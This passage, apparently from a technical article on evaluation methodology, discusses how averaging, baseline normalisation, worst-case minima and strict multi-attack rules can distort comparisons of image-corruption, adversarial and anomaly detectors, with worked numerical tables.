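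They then examined classifiers designed or shown to resist corruption, including two named after their training methods, ANT and AugMix. The table gives each classifier's mean corruption error, where lower is better. In the last column, the eight overlapping corruptions share 30% of the weight. This is equivalent to counting noise, blur and pixelation once each alongside the seven other corruptions, assuming each of the three has the average error of the eight.

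| Classifier | Eight overlapping corruptions | Seven others | All 15, equal weights | Overlapping group at 30% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 63.7 | 65.6 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 65.5 | 65.3 |

ANT leads only if the overlapping group has more than a third of the weight, and in ImageNet-C it has 53%. Compared with a standard network, all four classifiers in the study improved more on the overlapping group than on the rest. Laugros and colleagues attribute this to developers having used the benchmark as a guide. Noise and blur may also be easier to fix than other corruptions, and these results aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

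Their remedy is to add a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with those already there. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also builds benchmarks by measuring overlap. Avoiding overlap suits a claim about many distinct kinds of damage, but is less suitable for a user with badly focused cameras, for whom blur deserves extra weight. Corruptions outside the grid get no weight. When a plain square covered part of each image, three of the four classifiers made more errors than the standard network.

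Saturated conditions, where both detectors score near the maximum, pull the average difference towards zero. Both detectors score at least 95% in 11 of the 60 traffic-sign conditions, and the Mahalanobis detector leads by an average of 0.6 points there. Purview leads by an average of 7.9 points in the other 49. Reporting only those 49 would exaggerate Purview's advantage, because users also encounter easy conditions. But adding several more easy severity levels to the test could shrink Purview's average lead without any change to either detector.

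A single perturbation type can also strongly affect the average. Codec errors are only one of the 12 equally weighted types but account for 29% of Purview's total lead, and without them its average lead falls from 6.3 to about 4.9 points. The median lead over the 12 types is 6.4 points, almost the same as the mean, because the two small deficits offset the large lead on codec errors, so reporting the median alone would not reveal the influence of codec errors.

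### A different baseline can reverse the order

Dividing by a baseline's errors also weights the conditions. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists error rates for AlexNet, the mCE baseline, of 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on brightness changes. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore adds 1.63 times as much to the mCE as one point on impulse noise.

Dividing by a baseline's error rates puts the errors on a common scale, but the order of two detectors can depend on the choice of baseline, even though Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do". Suppose detector A has error rates of 10% and 40% on two perturbation types, and detector B has 20% and 25%. If the baseline's error rates are 20% and 80%, A has the lower average ratio (0.50 against 0.66). If they are 80% and 40%, B does (0.44 against 0.56).

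| Summary of the errors | A | B | Better detector |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Plain mean | 25.0% | 22.5% | B |
| Mean after dividing by (20, 80) | 0.50 | 0.66 | A |
| Mean after dividing by (80, 40) | 0.56 | 0.44 | B |
| Geometric mean | 20.0% | 22.4% | A |

Dividing by the baseline with errors of 20% and 80% gives the first type four times the weight of the second, which favours A. Dividing by the other baseline gives the second type twice the weight of the first, which favours B. The geometric mean favours A whichever baseline the researcher uses, because dividing by a baseline scales both detectors' geometric means by the same factor.

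Despite that consistency, B is the better choice if both types are equally common and all errors are equally serious, because it makes fewer errors. The geometric mean is also misleading when an error rate is zero. The Mahalanobis detector makes no errors in six traffic-sign conditions, so its geometric mean over all 60 is zero, which would make it look perfect.

Averaging the errors within each type first avoids the zeros. Purview's geometric mean error is then 31% lower than the Mahalanobis detector's. Averaging the error ratios instead gives a reduction of 27% with the Mahalanobis detector as the baseline and 35% with Purview as the baseline. Purview is therefore ahead with either baseline here.

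Large reversals are also unlikely with AlexNet, whose error rates on the 15 types differ by a factor of at most 1.63. The weights matter mainly when two classifiers are close. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average error beside the mCE, so readers can see whether the weighting matters. It also gives the source of its AlexNet figures, since papers have prepared the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways.

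### The worst condition and the worst attack

Purview's worst traffic-sign condition is the mildest noise, and the Mahalanobis detector's is the second-mildest dirty lens. Both scores are close to chance, probably because the corruption barely changes the image. In a target design, the minimum often depends more on the mildest level than on the detectors. The worst average for a perturbation type is more informative here, and it reverses the detectors' order. Purview's is 65.1%, on shadow, and the Mahalanobis detector's is 56.5%, on codec errors.

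The minimum also tends to be too low. If a detector had the same true accuracy in 60 conditions and each measurement had an independent standard error of 0.6 points, its lowest score would average about 1.4 points below that accuracy. Adding conditions can lower the minimum but never raise it, so minimums from grids of different sizes aren't comparable.

An attacker gives the worst case more practical importance. The lowest AUROC over a list of attacks describes an attacker who must choose one attack and use it on every image. Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, propose a stricter rule for an attacker who can try several attacks on each image:

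1. Apply every attack in a group to each clean image.
2. Discard the altered copies that don't fool the classifier.
3. Count the image as detected only if the detector flags every remaining copy.

Suppose two attacks always fool the classifier, and a detector catches each one on 80% of images. If the detector misses the same images for both attacks, the strict detection rate is also 80%. If the two sets of missed images have no images in common, the rate is 60%. The lowest detection rate for a single attack is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal this difference.

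To calculate a strict AUROC, a researcher can give each attacked image the lowest anomaly score among its successful copies, because all of those copies exceed a threshold exactly when the lowest score does. The paired bootstrap described earlier still works, provided it keeps all copies of an image together.

Granese and colleagues made four versions of each attack. Each version tries to maximise a different quantity: the classifier's loss, one of two measures of how far its prediction moves, or its uncertainty (measured by Gini impurity). The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks that limit the total change to the image, averaged over seven limits. KD-BU looks for images in sparse regions of the classifier's internal activations and also uses the classifier's uncertainty. FS compares the classifier's predictions before and after simplifying the image.

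| Detector | Loss | Prediction change (KL) | Prediction change (Fisher–Rao) | Uncertainty | Mean | Lowest | Strict rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| KD-BU | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 74.3 | 71.0 | 69.8 | 50.9 |
| FS | 92.8 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 73.5 | 88.0 | 73.5 | 75.4 |

KD-BU scores about 70% or more on every version but falls almost to chance under the strict rule, probably because different versions evade it on different images. FS's mean of 88.0% hides its weakness against attacks that maximise uncertainty.

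FS also scores higher under the strict rule than on its worst single version, which is possible only because the two figures cover different images. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on only 20 of 100 images, and the detector misses 10 of those. Another attack fools it on all 100, and the detector catches every one. The lowest detection rate is 50%, but the strict rate is 90%, because the strict rule also counts the 80 images on which only the second attack succeeded. Researchers should therefore report how many images each attack fooled the classifier on, or calculate both figures on the images where every attack succeeded.

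Strict scores are comparable only when the attacks are the same, since each extra attack is another chance to get past the detector. The rule also assumes that attackers don't know which detector they face, so it doesn't replace a test against an adaptive attacker.

The strict rule can favour combinations of specialised detectors. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) combines four simple detectors, each trained on one version of an attack and weak against some of the others. In one test against simultaneous attacks, the combination had an AUROC of 92.1%, compared with 76.1% for NSS, an established detector. Averaging the four detectors' separate results would not have shown how well they complement each other.

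### A simple rule that ranks second

Pooling many datasets can make very different detectors look alike. In *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025) tested a rule they call Quantiles on ADBench, a large collection of datasets. The rule's anomaly score is the share of an input's features whose values are below the 5% quantile or above the 95% quantile for that feature in the training data.

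Quantiles had the second-best mean rank of five detectors, behind DTE, a recent method, and did not differ significantly from any of the other four. But if the normal points form a ring, a point in the empty centre is clearly an anomaly, and Quantiles gives it a score of zero because both its coordinates are ordinary. A high mean rank on this collection is therefore weak evidence that a detector can find anomalies that depend on combinations of features.

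*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) had already found a similar contrast between pooled and separate results. Across its 57 datasets, none of 14 detectors trained without labels was statistically better than the others. The researchers then generated datasets that each contained one kind of anomaly, such as local or global. Local anomalies lie unusually far from their immediate neighbours, while global anomalies are spread over and slightly beyond the whole range of the data. According to Röchner and colleagues' summary, LOF was best for local anomalies and *k*-nearest neighbours for global ones. In these tests, the best detectors trained without labels for each kind of anomaly even beat methods trained with labels.

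Röchner and colleagues want researchers to compare detectors within scenarios. A scenario is a group of applications with the same technical requirements, such as the type of data, the kind of anomaly, the labels available and whether results must arrive in real time. Checking the quality of medical records and finding odd objects in astronomy could share a scenario if their requirements matched. Two medical applications could belong to different scenarios if only one needed an immediate alarm.

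They also give reasons for pooling. A large shared collection gives everyone the same reference point and guards against cherry-picking. With many scenarios and metrics, researchers could more easily find one on which their new detector wins, and results would be harder to compare across the field.

They answer that the application, not the detector, should determine the scenario and its metrics, and that authors can still report the common measures as well. This works if the community chooses the scenarios before the results exist. But they would also consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform indistinguishably, and merging after seeing the results weakens that protection by giving researchers another choice that can favour a detector.

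Splitting the results by scenario also leaves fewer datasets for each test. Dividing 57 datasets evenly among eight scenarios would leave about seven in each, fewer than the nine needed for an all-pairs comparison of five detectors. A sensible compromise is to report the pooled mean as the planned main result and the scenario results beside it, with intervals that show how little data some scenarios contain.

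Choosing datasets by their characteristics, without looking at the detectors' results, offers some protection against cherry-picking. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, selected five of 112 time series datasets this way. With their best method, the ranking of classifiers on those five correlated at 0.95 with the ranking on all 112, but in recommender systems their methods did little better than random selection. A small set that reproduces the pooled ranking also reproduces its faults, so selecting datasets this way saves computing time but doesn't answer the objection to pooling.

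Corruption grids raise the same issue on a smaller scale. Each corruption type is a possible scenario, and so is each severity range, since some detectors changed order with distance from the training data.

### One average as evidence of robustness

*Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection* claims "superior robustness" because its detector has the highest AUROC averaged over 12 conditions. The detector adds fine-grained noise to an image and measures how much the image's representation in CLIP changes, on the assumption that the change is smaller for generated images than for real ones. The conditions are blur, noise, cropping and JPEG compression, each applied at three strengths to images from OpenFake, a dataset with 34 image generators.

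That average is a good reason to prefer the detector if a user expects a similar mix of images and alterations, but it doesn't show that the detector loses less performance than the others. On unaltered OpenFake images, the new detector scores 88.1% and the next best, DTAD, scores 77.9%. If every alteration lowered all the detectors' scores by 15 points, the new one would still have the highest average, but none would be more robust than another. The paper should report how far each detector's score falls from its own clean score, measured against chance.

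The paper does plot each alteration separately. The new detector's performance drops noticeably under strong noise and compression, but DTAD's falls close to chance under strong compression, so the new detector plausibly resists compression better than DTAD. However, every curve pools the 34 generators and none has a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the pattern holds for most generators.

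On unaltered images, the new detector's average lead over DTAD is about 10 points, which hides the fact that DTAD scores higher on 11 of the 34 generators. Three generators (Aurora, DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6) account for 43% of the new detector's total lead. DTAD's AUROC on these three is between 23% and 39%, so it tends to rank real images as more likely to be generated than the generated ones. Without these three, the average lead falls to about 7 points.

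On GenImage, a dataset with eight generators, the average lead is much more fragile. The new detector averages 97.2% and WARPAD 95.6%, but each scores higher on four generators. The new detector leads by 13.2 points on Midjourney and trails by 11.3 on BigGAN. Without Midjourney, WARPAD has the higher average by 0.2 points. Two of the new detector's four wins are on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, and each detector scores almost the same on both versions. The new detector's lowest score on any generator is still higher than WARPAD's, at 88.6% against 84.0%.

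Some of the new detector's lead may also come from tuning. The detector uses the CLIP layer with the highest AUROC on OpenFake, the same dataset used for its main results and robustness test. The competing detectors used their official or previously reported settings.

### A fuller report

A report on the traffic-sign grid could begin with Purview's mean lead, its 95% interval based on the 12 type averages, and the smaller lead without codec errors. It should then show results by severity. The next table gives each detector's mean accuracy over the 12 types and its lowest accuracy on any type.

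| Severity | Mahalanobis mean | Purview mean | Lead, with 95% interval | Mahalanobis lowest | Purview lowest |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 62.0 | 69.1 | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) | 51.4 (snow) | 50.2 (noise) |
| 2 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 6.3 (1.2 to 11.4) | 51.3 (dirty lens) | 57.1 (dirty lens) |
| 3 | 78.1 | 85.0 | 6.9 (1.4 to 12.5) | 54.3 (shadow) | 65.6 (shadow) |
| 4 | 81.1 | 88.5 | 7.4 (0.7 to 14.2) | 51.4 (shadow) | 69.0 (shadow) |
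| 5 | 87.5 | 91.2 | 3.8 (−2.3 to 9.8) | 56.1 (codec error) | 72.1 (shadow) |

Purview's lowest score improves steadily with severity, while the Mahalanobis detector's stays between 51% and 56%. At level 5, Purview loses more conditions than it wins, but its lowest score is still 16 points higher than the Mahalanobis detector's. This gap would matter to a user who needs a detector with no serious weakness to strong corruption, and neither the win count nor the mean shows it.

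A plot can show the same results with one thin line per type behind a thick line for the mean. The plots for both detectors should use the same vertical scale and mark chance at 50%. Since severity levels aren't equally spaced, readers shouldn't interpret the slope as a rate.

The report should also give the results for each perturbation type. The last column of the next table gives Purview's smallest lead at any severity level, or its largest deficit if it ever trails.

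| Perturbation type | Mahalanobis mean | Purview mean | Levels Purview wins | Purview's worst difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codec error | 56.5 | 78.7 | 5 of 5 | +15.6 |
| Noise | 62.8 | 70.9 | 3 of 5 | −3.5 |
| Shadow | 57.8 | 65.1 | 4 of 5 | −5.9 |
| Dirty lens | 65.1 | 72.1 | 3 of 5 | −2.9 |
| Darkening | 88.1 | 95.1 | 3 of 5 | −0.2 |
| Decolorization | 72.2 | 78.6 | 4 of 5 | −3.5 |
| Rain | 89.8 | 96.1 | 5 of 5 | +1.1 |
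| Gaussian blur | 78.5 | 83.4 | 3 of 5 | −2.7 |
| Lens blur | 77.0 | 81.2 | 4 of 5 | −1.7 |
| Haze | 93.2 | 96.5 | 2 of 5 | −1.6 |
| Exposure | 93.8 | 92.8 | 1 of 5 | −8.2 |
| Snow | 78.5 | 78.4 | 3 of 5 | −7.6 |

Unlike the worst score, the worst difference shows how much a user could lose by switching from the Mahalanobis detector to Purview. The largest observed loss is 8.2 points, at the second level of exposure. The largest observed loss from switching the other way is 28.2 points, on the most severe codec errors.

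In a nuisance design, the severity table should start with a row for unaltered inputs, so that readers can separate a detector's performance on clean inputs from what it loses when inputs are altered. For attacks, the report should replace severity levels with the attack's strength, and give the lowest score, the strict score and the number of images each attack fooled. Publishing the result for every condition, as Lee and colleagues did, lets readers apply weights that match their use.
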